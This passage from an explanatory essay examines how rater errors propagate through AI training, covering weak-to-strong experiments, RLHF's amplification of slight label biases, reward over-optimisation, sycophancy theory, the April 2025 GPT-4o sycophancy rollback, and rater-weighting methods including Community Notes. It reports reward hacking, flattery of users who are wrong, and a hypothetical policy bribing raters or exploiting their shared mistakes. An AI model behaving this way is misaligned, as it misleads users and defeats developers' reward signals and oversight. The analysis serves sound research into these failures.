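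If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap. The largest students often recovered about half the gap on ordinary language tasks. On reward modelling, using the comparisons that trained ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, which would mean 62% accuracy in this example.

Adding a term to the training loss that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions raised the figure on language tasks to nearly 80% in the best case. The team found nothing comparable for reward modelling. Training a chain of models of increasing size, each taught by the one before, helped with chess puzzles but not with reward models.

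The students also learned their teachers' mistakes. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy on the reward-modelling task often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data. Stopping training at peak accuracy recovered about 5 more points of the gap, but finding that peak required the correct labels. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student trained only to match its teacher would copy it perfectly and recover none of the gap. This weakens the case for buying more labels from raters who make the same errors.

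Preliminary tests suggested that student models do better when the teacher's errors are hard to imitate. Larger students also copied fewer errors. A model can easily learn a rater's habit of choosing the polished answer, but random slips have no pattern to learn. Consistent with this, the reward models that Wang and colleagues trained on Anthropic's crowd labels did not copy all of the labels' apparent mistakes.

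The 10% result is nearly three years old, and it is only an analogy for human teaching. Burns and colleagues warn that small models may make different mistakes from people. Language models have read a great deal of human writing, so human mistakes may be easier for them to imitate than a small model's. The experiment also used people's preferences as the correct labels for reward modelling, so it couldn't show whether a student model would avoid copying errors in those preferences.

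Later theoretical work reaches similar conclusions. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the main limits come from the teacher's quality and the training objective, and advises against training the student for too long. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. This guarantee offers little help with an error the student has learned from its teacher, because the two agree on it.

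## What training against the reward model does to label errors

A slight error in the reward model's scores can have a large effect on the finished system's behaviour, because training pushes the system towards answers that score highly, whether or not they deserve it. This weakens the case for crowd labels, which assumes that small label errors do only a little harm to the system.

### From a slight preference to a habit

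Under the drift penalty, the ideal policy is proportional to the starting policy times e^(r/β), where r is the reward model's score and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose raters favour a worthless feature, such as a cheerful opening line, and choose the cheerful answer 53% of the time when two answers are otherwise equal. This corresponds to a score gap of ln(53/47), or about 0.12. Training then multiplies the odds of a cheerful opening by e^(0.12/β).

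| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of outputs, from 50% | Share of outputs, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 53% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 56% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77% | 27% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 92% | 55% |
| 0.02 | about 400 | 99.8% | 98% |

At β = 1, a policy that starts at 50% ends up matching the raters' 53-to-47 split. Lower values of β produce a more uneven split from the same labels.

If the feature adds the same amount to every score, and the starting model uses it equally often in good and bad answers, the policy can learn it without giving up real quality. For example, the policy can learn to give accurate answers with cheerful openings. Those are a minor nuisance, but the same reasoning applies to harmful features, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong.

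Biases of this size are hard to find by inspecting labels. The feature's share stays below 55% at β = 0.1 only if the score gap is below 0.02, which means raters prefer the feature no more than 50.5% of the time. Distinguishing 50.5% from an even split by two standard errors takes about 40,000 comparisons of answers that differ only in that feature.

Label noise can also make a bias worse indirectly. In the earlier example, raters flipped 40% of their judgements about facts, and the learned worth of a correct fact fell from 1.39 to 0.24. To reward correct facts as strongly as clean labels would at β = 1, the developer has to lower β to 0.17, which raises the share of cheerful openings from 53% to 67%.

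### Choosing the best answer also chooses errors

Random errors also cause problems. More labels reduce them, but once the reward model is trained, each answer's score contains some fixed error that scoring the answer again doesn't change.

Suppose a system writes 100 equally good answers and shows the user the one the reward model scores highest, a method called best-of-N sampling. If the scoring errors follow a normal distribution centered on zero, they cancel across all 100 answers, but the error in the chosen answer's score is on average 2.5 standard deviations above zero.

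Real answers also differ in quality, so the highest-scoring answer is usually both better than average and overrated. The table compares two invented cases. In the first, true quality and random error each have a standard deviation of 1. In the second, the reward model scores ordinary answers without error, but one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that the model rewards, giving it a score of +5 when its true quality is −5.

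| Answers to choose from | Random error: score | Random error: true quality | Rare flaw: score | Rare flaw: true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 4.4 | −2.0 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 5.0 | −5.0 |

With random error, half of the apparent gain is not real, but true quality keeps rising. The rare flaw leads to over-optimisation, in which true quality rises at first and then collapses while the score keeps climbing.

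Collecting four times as many labels would roughly halve the random error, and 2.2 of the 2.8 points gained by choosing from 100 answers would then be real improvement. The extra labels would not remove the flaw if the raters also mistake it for a merit.

### Over-optimisation in experiments

Stiennon and colleagues saw this pattern in their summarisation project. As they weakened the drift penalty, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people liked the summaries more at first and then less. Some of the over-optimised summaries contained strings of question marks and the phrase "pls halp". Raters are unlikely to have wanted either, so the reward model probably gave wrong scores to text unlike any in its training data.

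Gao, Schulman and Hilton then studied the effect systematically. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, as Aouad and colleagues later did. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), enough training against an imperfect reward model can lower the gold score, and so can best-of-N sampling. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gap between the imperfect model's score and the gold score grows predictably as optimisation gets stronger.

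That work measured how far a developer can optimise a policy. Aouad and colleagues also varied the number of labels. They compare reward optimisation to picking the best of several draws from a normal distribution using only noisy comparisons, which is close to the random-error case above. Their formula held for both best-of-N sampling and reweighting the policy by an exponential of the score. On this account, a developer with more labels can optimise further before true quality stops improving.

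Another remedy is to collect fresh feedback as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on it. Wolf and colleagues found that this slows over-optimisation but that each round helps less than the one before, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. The survey also reports over-optimisation in methods that train the policy directly on preference labels, so removing the separate reward model does not avoid the problem.

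The gold-model experiments leave out label bias by design. The same model supplies the labels and scores the outcome, so its scores are correct by definition. The experiments can therefore measure the gap between a reward model and its raters, which a developer can reduce with more labels from the same people, but not the gap between the raters and the truth. Stiennon and colleagues' test had a similar limit, because people judged the final summaries and would have missed any fault that people generally miss.

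### Agreeing with users who are wrong

Sycophancy is the tendency of a chatbot to endorse what the user believes even when the belief is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes it more common. In the notation used here, their main result is

change in rate of agreement = Cov(agreement, e^(r/β)) / average of e^(r/β)

The covariance and the average are both taken over the starting model's answers to one prompt. Agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers tend to have larger values of e^(r/β). If every answer either agrees with the user or corrects the user, the formula becomes

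change = p(1 − p)(m_agree − m_correct) / (p · m_agree + (1 − p) · m_correct)

Here p is the share of the starting model's answers that agree, and each m is the average of e^(r/β) within its group. With p = 0.5, a score gap of 0.12 and β = 0.1, the ratio of the two averages is 3.3 to 1 and agreement rises by 27 points, as in the first table. Because of the factor p(1 − p), a starting model that almost never endorses a falsehood changes little. The same training raises agreement from 1% to only about 3%.

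Shapira and colleagues also give a simpler test that avoids e^(r/β). Under weak optimisation, agreement rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. To trace this gap in average scores to the labels, they take each pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, convert the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer into a score gap, and average the gaps. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly, this average equals the gap in the reward model.

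The average can mislead, though. Suppose nine in ten of the agreeing answers are mildly flattering and beat any correcting answer 60% of the time, while the tenth is absurdly flattering and wins only 1% of the time. The average gap is −0.09, so the test predicts that training will make agreement less common. But if half of the starting model's answers agree, training raises that share to 57% at β = 1 and 98% at β = 0.1, because the policy drops the absurd answers and keeps the mildly flattering ones. The test gives the right direction only when β is above about 10, which is extremely weak optimisation. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that a few extreme answers can reverse the sign of the average, and that stronger optimisation can reverse the direction of the change.

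One test of the theory used questions with known answers, adding a remark such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure" or challenging the chatbot's first reply. For each prompt, 64 answers were generated under an instruction to agree with the user and 64 under an instruction to correct mistakes. Public reward models trained on human comparisons then scored them all. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, a share that was similar for three reward models with about 0.4 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

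The team then split the prompts by the sign of this gap and applied best-of-N sampling to answers from a different language model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement and fell on those where it had favoured correction. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because a gap measured on one model's answers predicted another model's behaviour. The second model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning, but the team reported that result for all the prompts together, so it is a weaker test.

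The 30% to 40% figure is less secure. The instruction to agree may also have produced a warmer style, which reward models might score higher regardless of agreement. Some prompts had no false belief to correct, including one in which the user asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and guesses blue. The experiment didn't examine any rater's labels, so it can't show whether the raters preferred agreement or the reward models learned to reward it in some other way.

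Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person shares any misconception in the prompt. Visitors to Chatbot Arena and users who rate a chatbot's replies both judge answers to their own prompts. Independent raters, expert or not, would share the user's mistake less often. Nobody appears to have tested this yet, although a test would only require a second group of people to label the same answers.

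The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief:

penalty = max(0, β · ln(m_agree / m_correct))

If all agreeing answers have the same undeserved bonus of 0.12, the penalty is 0.12. In the example with absurd flattery, it is 0.39 at β = 0.1. The penalty is just enough to return agreement to the starting model's rate, and Shapira and colleagues prove that no other policy meeting that condition is closer to the one the developer would have trained without it. They did not test the penalty, but earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the score.

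In practice, a developer would need a detector for agreement, and the policy might learn to endorse a claim in ways the detector misses. The developer would also need to know which of the users' beliefs are false. For medical or legal beliefs, that would probably require expert labels.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT for this kind of behaviour. It started releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had decided something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

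The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had earlier written in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

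A modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores flattery at −0.2 and users' ratings score it at +0.4. If the ratings have a weight of 20%, the combined score for flattery is −0.08, and at β = 0.1 its share of outputs falls from 50% to 31%. At a weight of 40%, the combined score is +0.04 and the share rises to 60%. (OpenAI has not published its weights, so these figures are invented.)

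Before the update's release, automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy among its release checks, and it released the update because of the good test results, despite the testers' concerns. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block future releases over qualitative concerns even when user tests look good.

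This is partly because the user tests were not independent of the training. The tests relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, that preference both distorts the reward and improves the test result.

The testers were closer to the truth than the user tests, but this is weak evidence that experts label better than a crowd. Some testers had vague concerns about a change in tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. They were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's rules for its models' behaviour, not doctors or psychologists. OpenAI did not say who supplied the labels for its main reward signal, which may have come from trained annotators or a paid crowd. It also did not publish a test that removed only the thumbs signal, so how much that signal contributed to the sycophancy is unknown.

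Ordinary users also helped expose the problem, since their feedback was among the evidence OpenAI reviewed that weekend. A person can enjoy a flattering reply and still find the chatbot tiresome or worrying after two days. The episode is therefore stronger evidence against using quick reactions as a reward signal than against using ordinary people as judges.

### Engagement ranking

Recommender systems have long relied on users' quick reactions. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the posts Twitter's engagement-based algorithm chose for each user with the most recent posts from the accounts the user followed, and asked the users about both. The algorithm showed more emotionally charged posts and more hostility towards political opponents. Users said such posts made them feel worse about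 the other side, and they did not prefer the political posts the algorithm had chosen.

A feed shows only a few of the available posts, so ranking is highly selective. Suppose 20% of posts are angry, predicted engagement follows a normal distribution, and anger raises it by half a standard deviation. Angry posts then make up 26% of the feed if it shows the top half of all posts, and 48% if it shows only the top 1%.

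Milli and colleagues also examined ranking posts by people's stated preferences instead. Angry and hostile posts became less common, but there were signs that users would see more posts that supported their own political views, so it is debatable whether the change is an improvement. The audit did not test whether experts would do better, because the same ordinary users supplied both the clicks and the stated preferences. It does show that the result depends heavily on what a platform asks its users, and that clicks are a poor measure of whether users wanted to see a post.

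### Do better learners copy more of the raters' errors?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes this reasoning to its extreme in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A system that predicts their ratings as well as possible therefore reproduces those errors and learns a distorted version of what people want. If a powerful system then searches for the highest possible rating, it will look for cases in which raters are mistaken. Yudkowsky concludes that perfectly learning and maximising the raters' rewards would kill them.

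Zack Davis replied with a dialogue, *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*. Its optimistic character, Simplicia, grants that the argument sounds plausible as philosophy but doubts that it fits the evidence. She points out that neural networks can learn to read digits from mostly wrong labels, and asks why biased ratings shouldn't likewise cause a small loss of performance instead of "death". The conversation is interrupted before the pessimist, Doomimir, can respond.

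Simplicia's evidence doesn't cover the errors that concern Yudkowsky, in which most raters make the same mistake. In the digit experiments, the right label was still the most common one. The networks were also tested only on ordinary digits. Searching through millions of strange images for the one that a network most confidently classifies as a seven would be a closer analogy to training a policy against a reward model.

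Yudkowsky's conclusion also has a gap, because it assumes perfect learning and perfect maximisation. Real reward models learn their raters' errors only partly, and in OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments the larger student models copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes. Developers also limit the maximisation with the drift penalty and can stop training early. Simplicia is right that it is an empirical question how much of a systematic error remains after all this.

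The drift penalty protects much better against errors that reward rare behaviors than against errors that reward common ones. Raising a common habit such as flattery from 50% of outputs to 92% adds only 0.41 units of KL divergence. Raising something the starting model does once in a million answers, such as trying to bribe the rater, to half of all outputs adds 6.2 units. Training also can't reinforce a bribe that the policy never offers. Mild, familiar faults that raters slightly like are therefore the most likely to spread, and the GPT-4o update fits that description.

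The protection against rare behaviour depends on β. At β = 1, a one-in-a-million output has to score 13.8 points above the alternatives to make up half of all outputs, and raters' preferences are almost never that lopsided. At β = 0.1, a lead of 1.4 points is enough, which corresponds to 80% of raters preferring that output. A policy that can find such outputs could then exploit a mistake that most raters make, even if the starting model almost never produced them.

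## Correcting a crowd without expert labels

When a developer can't pay experts to check crowd labels, statistical methods can still estimate each rater's accuracy from how often the raters agree with one another. If raters make mistakes independently, accurate raters agree with others more often than careless ones do. Giving more weight to labels from the raters estimated to be more accurate can remove more noise than a majority vote. But without outside information, these methods treat a mistake that most raters share as the right answer.

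### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979. Its simplest version gives each rater a single accuracy and works like this:

1. Take the majority's choice on each pair as a first guess at the right answer.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy as the share of pairs on which they match that guess.
3. Use these accuracies to recalculate how likely each answer is to be right.
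4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures settle, counting an answer that is 70% likely to be right as 70% of a match.

In step 3, each rater's vote multiplies the odds of the answer they chose by p/(1 − p), where p is their estimated accuracy. A vote from a rater who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds by 9, and a vote from one who is right 70% of the time multiplies them by 2.3.

Suppose three raters judge 100 pairs. Rater 1 is right 90% of the time and raters 2 and 3 are right 70% of the time, but the developer doesn't know this. If they err independently, all three should agree on about 45 pairs. Rater 1 should be outvoted on 13, and raters 2 and 3 on 21 each. The method then runs as follows:

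| Round | Estimated accuracy, rater 1 | Estimated accuracy, raters 2 and 3 | Chance that rater 1 is right when outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 79% | 32% |
| 2 | 85% | 74% | 41% |
| 7 | 87% | 71% | 51% |
| Settled | 90% | 70% | 62% |

By the seventh round, the method gives rater 1's answer even when the other two raters both disagree. The majority vote is right on about 87 pairs, and the method's final answers are right on about 90. They are no more accurate than rater 1's labels alone, but without the method the developer would not have known which rater to use.

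The method can find the accuracies because they determine how often raters agree. For two raters i and j who err independently,

2 × (share of pairs on which they agree) − 1 = (2p_i − 1)(2p_j − 1)

Rater 1 agrees with each of the others on 66 pairs, and the other two agree with each other on 58. The left-hand side is therefore 0.32 for the first two combinations and 0.16 for the third, so (2p_1 − 1)² = 0.32 × 0.32 / 0.16 = 0.64. Taking the square root as 0.8 gives rater 1 an accuracy of 90%. Taking it as −0.8 gives rater 1 an accuracy of 10% and the others 30%, which fits the data equally well. The method arrives at the first solution only because it starts from the majority vote and so assumes that most raters are usually right, which is much the same assumption that Condorcet's theorem needs.

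Shared mistakes cause a different failure. Suppose raters 2 and 3 always choose the more polished answer, which is better in 60 of the 100 pairs, while rater 1 is still right 90% of the time. Raters 2 and 3 form the majority on every pair, and rater 1 agrees with them on only 58 pairs.

| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 90% | 58% |
| Raters 2 and 3 | 60% | 100% |

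Further rounds change nothing, because the method treats two raters who always agree with each other as infallible. It ignores the accurate rater and gets 40 pairs wrong. Adding raters with the same taste for polish would only make the estimates look more reliable. Answers alone can't show whether a rater who often disagrees with the others is careless or has avoided a mistake they share.

### Rater weights in reward learning

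Reward models learn from similar comparisons, so researchers have tried weighting raters when training them. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024), an early attempt from the US Army's research laboratory, trained simulated robots on comparisons from simulated crowds. The method measures how strongly each rater's choices vary with everyone else's and gives more weight to raters whose choices fit the main pattern. It then takes a weighted vote on each pair and trains the reward model on the results.

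The simulated raters mostly had error rates between 15% and 40%. The team drew 100 random crowds of each of three sizes (7, 11 and 15 raters), and the weighted vote had fewer errors than a simple majority in about 90% of them. The improvement was usually between zero and four percentage points, and was larger when the raters differed more in accuracy. Weighting also helped the robots learn to move better when the labels came from a crowd chosen because weighting reduced its errors by about four points, but the robots gained little when the crowd was chosen because weighting made little difference.

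This is a modest gain, and the design is expensive because every rater has to label every pair. With 15 raters, a developer would pay for 15 labels per pair, when the same budget could buy single labels on 15 times as many pairs.

The rater weights also revealed minority groups. When 11 raters wanted a robot to run forward and four wanted it to jump high, the weights separated the two groups. After more training, the robot could do both, the groups stopped disagreeing, and the separation disappeared. With real people, a developer would still have to decide whether a minority had a different goal or were all making the same mistake.

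Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, removed the need for several labels per pair. They give each rater k a trust value α_k and fit it together with the reward model:

P(rater k prefers A to B) = σ( α_k (r_A − r_B) )

If A scores 1.39 higher than B, a rater with a trust of 1 chooses A 80% of the time. A rater with a trust of 0 chooses at random, and one with a trust of −1 chooses A 20% of the time. The last rater's labels are useful once they are reversed. Raters can judge entirely different pairs because all their labels train the same reward model.

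The two square roots are a problem here too. Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but a robot trained on the reversed reward would learn to do the opposite of what people want. To address this, Hosseini and colleagues start with equal trust in everyone and equal scores for everything, so that the first update follows the larger group. They compared this neutral start with a random one, using simulated raters who were reliable, random or consistently wrong. The table shows how often the learned reward had the correct sign in 200 runs.

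| Raters | Neutral start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 consistently wrong | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 consistently wrong | 0% | 62.5% |

In further tests with ten raters, the neutral start succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered the consistently wrong ones, but failed when the reliable raters were outnumbered.

When the method finds the right direction, it can help a great deal. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to sweep an object into a hole, and one of the four raters was consistently wrong. A system that weighted all labels equally almost never learned the task, while one that used trust values succeeded about 85% of the time. Hosseini and colleagues also tested a version of Dawid and Skene's approach on a walking robot, with two reliable raters, two random ones and one who was consistently wrong. That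 version learned more slowly than the trust-value system and levelled off at a score of about 850, compared with 950.

Real crowds may contain few people who are wrong about everything. But in the robot-hand datasets that Yang and colleagues examined, the labels contradicted the simulator's formula more than half the time. If the formula was right, training from a neutral start would probably have produced the reversed reward. A single trust value also can't describe a rater who judges style well and facts badly, the combination that earlier led a reward model to score polished, wrong answers higher. Hosseini and colleagues don't let trust vary with the question, and leave that to future work.

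### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, uses a different kind of correction on a very large crowd. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X launched the system in 2021 under the name Birdwatch and publishes its ratings and code. The main part of its algorithm resembles a recommender that predicts film ratings:

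predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The rater term accounts for people who rate every note generously or harshly. The two viewpoints are positions on a line, which the system learns from the ratings, so volunteers don't have to state their politics. Volunteers who like the same notes end up close together. The product of the two viewpoints raises the predicted rating when rater and note are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note term captures what remains, which is how helpful people find the note after the model has accounted for its viewpoint.

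X uses the note term to decide which notes everyone sees, whereas an ordinary recommender would use the viewpoints to show people notes from their own side. In *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues explain that X displays a note if this term reaches 0.4 and labels the note unhelpful if the term falls below −0.05. The full system adds further models and checks.

Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 have a viewpoint of −1, the overall mean is 0.3 and all the rater terms are zero. Two notes have the same average rating:

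| | Partisan note | Bridging note |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from the 80 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Average rating from the 20 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Average over all 100 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Note viewpoint | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note term | 0.2 | 0.5 |

For the partisan note, the model predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for the first group and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the second. Viewpoints explain most of the note's support, so its note term stays below 0.4 and X does not display the note. Recruiting another thousand raters from the larger group wouldn't change this. The fitting procedure also penalises large note terms more heavily than large viewpoints, so the fitted model explains ratings by viewpoint where possible.

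Dawid and Skene's method would take the larger group's approval as the right answer and mark the other 20 raters as unreliable. Community Notes keeps their ratings and uses the disagreement to identify partisan notes. This protects it against mistakes that only one group makes, but not against mistakes that both groups make, because a false note that everyone finds convincing gets a high note term.

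### Volunteers and professional fact-checkers

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with a system like X's. Its statement, *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes*, argued that experts have biases and that these had affected what fact-checkers chose to check and how. Fact-checking organisations replied in an open letter that Meta had required them to meet standards of nonpartisanship. They also pointed out that they had no power to remove posts. Meta's argument is an example of the wider complaint that a small group of experts may share a bias.

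*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), by Allen and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that a crowd can match professionals. The researchers asked 1,128 Americans to rate the accuracy of 207 news articles from the headline and opening sentence, while three professional fact-checkers researched each article. The average rating from a small crowd with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans correlated with the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with each other. This is a strong result for cheap labels, but the researchers chose the articles and balanced the crowd, whereas volunteers on X choose what to rate and a small minority of them cast most of the ratings.

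A crowd's accuracy may also depend on the subject. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) cite earlier research in which crowd ratings of credibility matched journalists' ratings more closely than scientists' ratings.

Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that professional fact-checkers are slow and can cover only a small fraction of what people post. According to *Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024), volunteers had written more than 1.28 million notes on over 738,000 posts by October 2024, but most of these notes never appeared. Only about one in ten posts with a proposed note ended up displaying one, though the paper gives two inconsistent figures for this share, 12.5% and 9%.

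Waiting for agreement also delays corrections. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite an estimate that a note reduces reposts by about 50% if it appears within 12 hours but by less than 10% after about 48 hours. A system that requires agreement between opponents is therefore likely to be slowest on disputed posts, where a correction may matter most.

Coverage is especially thin in small languages. Only 1,921 of the 2.33 million notes that Andreou and Sirivianos analysed were in Greek script. X published 7.8% of these, compared with 10.9% of all notes. The gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the number of ratings per note, so the main problem was a shortage of raters. Most fact-checking organisations would also struggle to cover every language, but they don't need volunteers from opposing sides to agree on each correction.

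People who write notes are no more neutral than anyone else. Andreou and Sirivianos found that 71% of notes fell on the writer's side of the main line of disagreement, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The scoring rule limits how much this bias affects what readers see, which is an advantage over a fact-checking office whose staff share an outlook.

The two systems also overlap. In *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025), Borenstein and colleagues found that notes cited fact-checkers up to five times as often as earlier research had reported, and concluded that good notes depend heavily on professional work. Andreou and Sirivianos cite another 2025 study that found only limited reliance. Even if most notes never link to a fact-check, replacing professional fact-checkers would remove a source that volunteers use for some of the harder claims.

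### One line of disagreement or two

The note term removes only the disagreement that the viewpoints describe, and X gives each rater a single viewpoint. To find out whether one is enough, Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the basic model to 212.9 million public ratings from 1.07 million people. They also fitted versions with different numbers of viewpoints to a smaller, later data release and tested how well each predicted held-out ratings.

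| Viewpoints per rater | Typical prediction error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.377 |
| One | 0.309 |
| Two | 0.290 |
| Three | 0.289 |

The second viewpoint clearly improves prediction, while the third adds almost nothing. The researchers interpret the first as left against right and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. To check whether the second was more than a label for certain topics, they estimated raters' positions without any notes about COVID or Ukraine. Those positions helped predict how the same people rated notes on both topics. This is good evidence for a second kind of disagreement, though the test could not confirm that it concerns trust in institutions.

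Goyal and colleagues give two reasons to keep a single viewpoint. A typical rater judges fewer than 1% of notes, so additional viewpoints may fit noise, and one dimension accounts for over 83% of the variation in votes in the US Congress. But the predictions on unseen ratings are fairly direct evidence against the concern about noise, and people who rate posts about vaccines may disagree in ways that members of Congress do not.

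The second viewpoint is strongly related to which notes X publishes. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly divided people politically, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement along the second viewpoint, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most.

These notes had low note terms in both versions, so X's current rule would still reject them under a model with two viewpoints, and some may simply be poor notes. X would have to decide which disagreements a note needs to bridge. It would publish fewer notes if it required approval across both lines, and more if it required approval across either. Ratings that show people disagree about institutions don't settle whether readers who distrust a health agency should be able to block a correction that relies on it.

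### Careless raters and conforming raters

After allowing for viewpoints, the basic Community Notes model gives every rater equal influence on the note term. Someone who marks every note as helpful counts as much as someone who checks the sources. Goyal and colleagues propose giving each rater a sensitivity ρ that multiplies the note term:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + ρ × note term + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

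A rater whose ratings rise and fall with the note terms gets a high ρ, and one who follows only their own side gets a low one. The usual reliability methods can't make this distinction because they score raters by their agreement with the consensus, and on a political note a person may agree with the consensus purely out of loyalty to their side.

The team fitted this model to 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election. It needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings than the existing model to reach the same accuracy. The sensitivities were fairly stable for active raters. When the team split each person's ratings in half at random and estimated sensitivity from each half, the two estimates correlated at 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings, but only 0.33 for people with 20 to 50.

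Goyal and colleagues also replaced some real raters' ratings with partisan, random or always-favourable ones. The sensitivities separated these raters from the others well. In a coordinated attack, groups gave the lowest rating to good notes from the other side. The average squared change in the targeted notes' scores was 8% to 39% smaller than under the existing model.

The evidence for the saving in ratings is limited because nobody knows the true quality of the notes. The team measured accuracy by comparing each model's early estimates with its own later ones, so a model whose estimates quickly settled on wrong values would score well. To test the models against known quality, the team added a simulation in which 30% of raters ignored quality. The new model's squared error was 0.143, compared with 0.194 for the existing one. But the simulated good raters made independent errors, so the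 simulation doesn't test what happens when careful raters share a mistake. Someone who spotted such a mistake would disagree with the learned note terms and could lose influence.

Rewarding agreement may also change how people rate. In September 2022 X introduced a score that rises when a person's ratings match the final verdict on a note and falls when they don't. New contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings before and after 1 October 2022. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between how they rated a note and how closely its viewpoint matched their own fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

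The researchers interpret this as strategic conformity. In their model, a person's rating is a weighted average of their honest opinion and the verdict they expect, so the ratings are no longer independent. For example, someone who privately rates a note at 0.2, expects a verdict of 0.8 and gives each equal weight submits 0.5.

The evidence for this is only observational. Elon Musk bought the company in late October 2022, and X relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the time it introduced the score. The weaker link between viewpoint and rating could also be an improvement, if people had begun to judge notes on their merits. These comparisons measure how people rated notes, not whether the published notes were true, despite the paper's subtitle, *Does Community-Based Moderation Get It Right?*

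Alimohammadi and colleagues suggest giving more weight to people whose ratings the model predicts well:

weight = 1 / (average squared prediction error for that rater)

A consistent dissenter would keep their influence under this rule. In a test on ratings from 2023 and 2024, the rule reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7%.

Goyal and colleagues considered the same rule and rejected it, because the easiest people to predict are often committed partisans. If the model predicts a partisan's ratings to within 0.1 and a thoughtful moderate's to within 0.3, the partisan gets nine times the weight. In the real data, the weights rose sharply with the strength of a rater's viewpoint. The objection is serious because the note term is meant to capture support that partisanship doesn't explain, and a model that predicts ratings better doesn't necessarily identify better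 notes. However, their own rule gives more influence to people who follow the learned consensus, so raters who understood it would have a reason to conform. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that any reputation score gives people an incentive to manipulate it.

### Training language models on the note term

The note term could also serve as a reward for training a language model to write notes. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, call this reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different kinds of raters would judge a new note, and the system would calculate the note term from these predictions. The language model would then be trained to write notes with a higher term. People would still rate the finished notes and decide which ones X displays.

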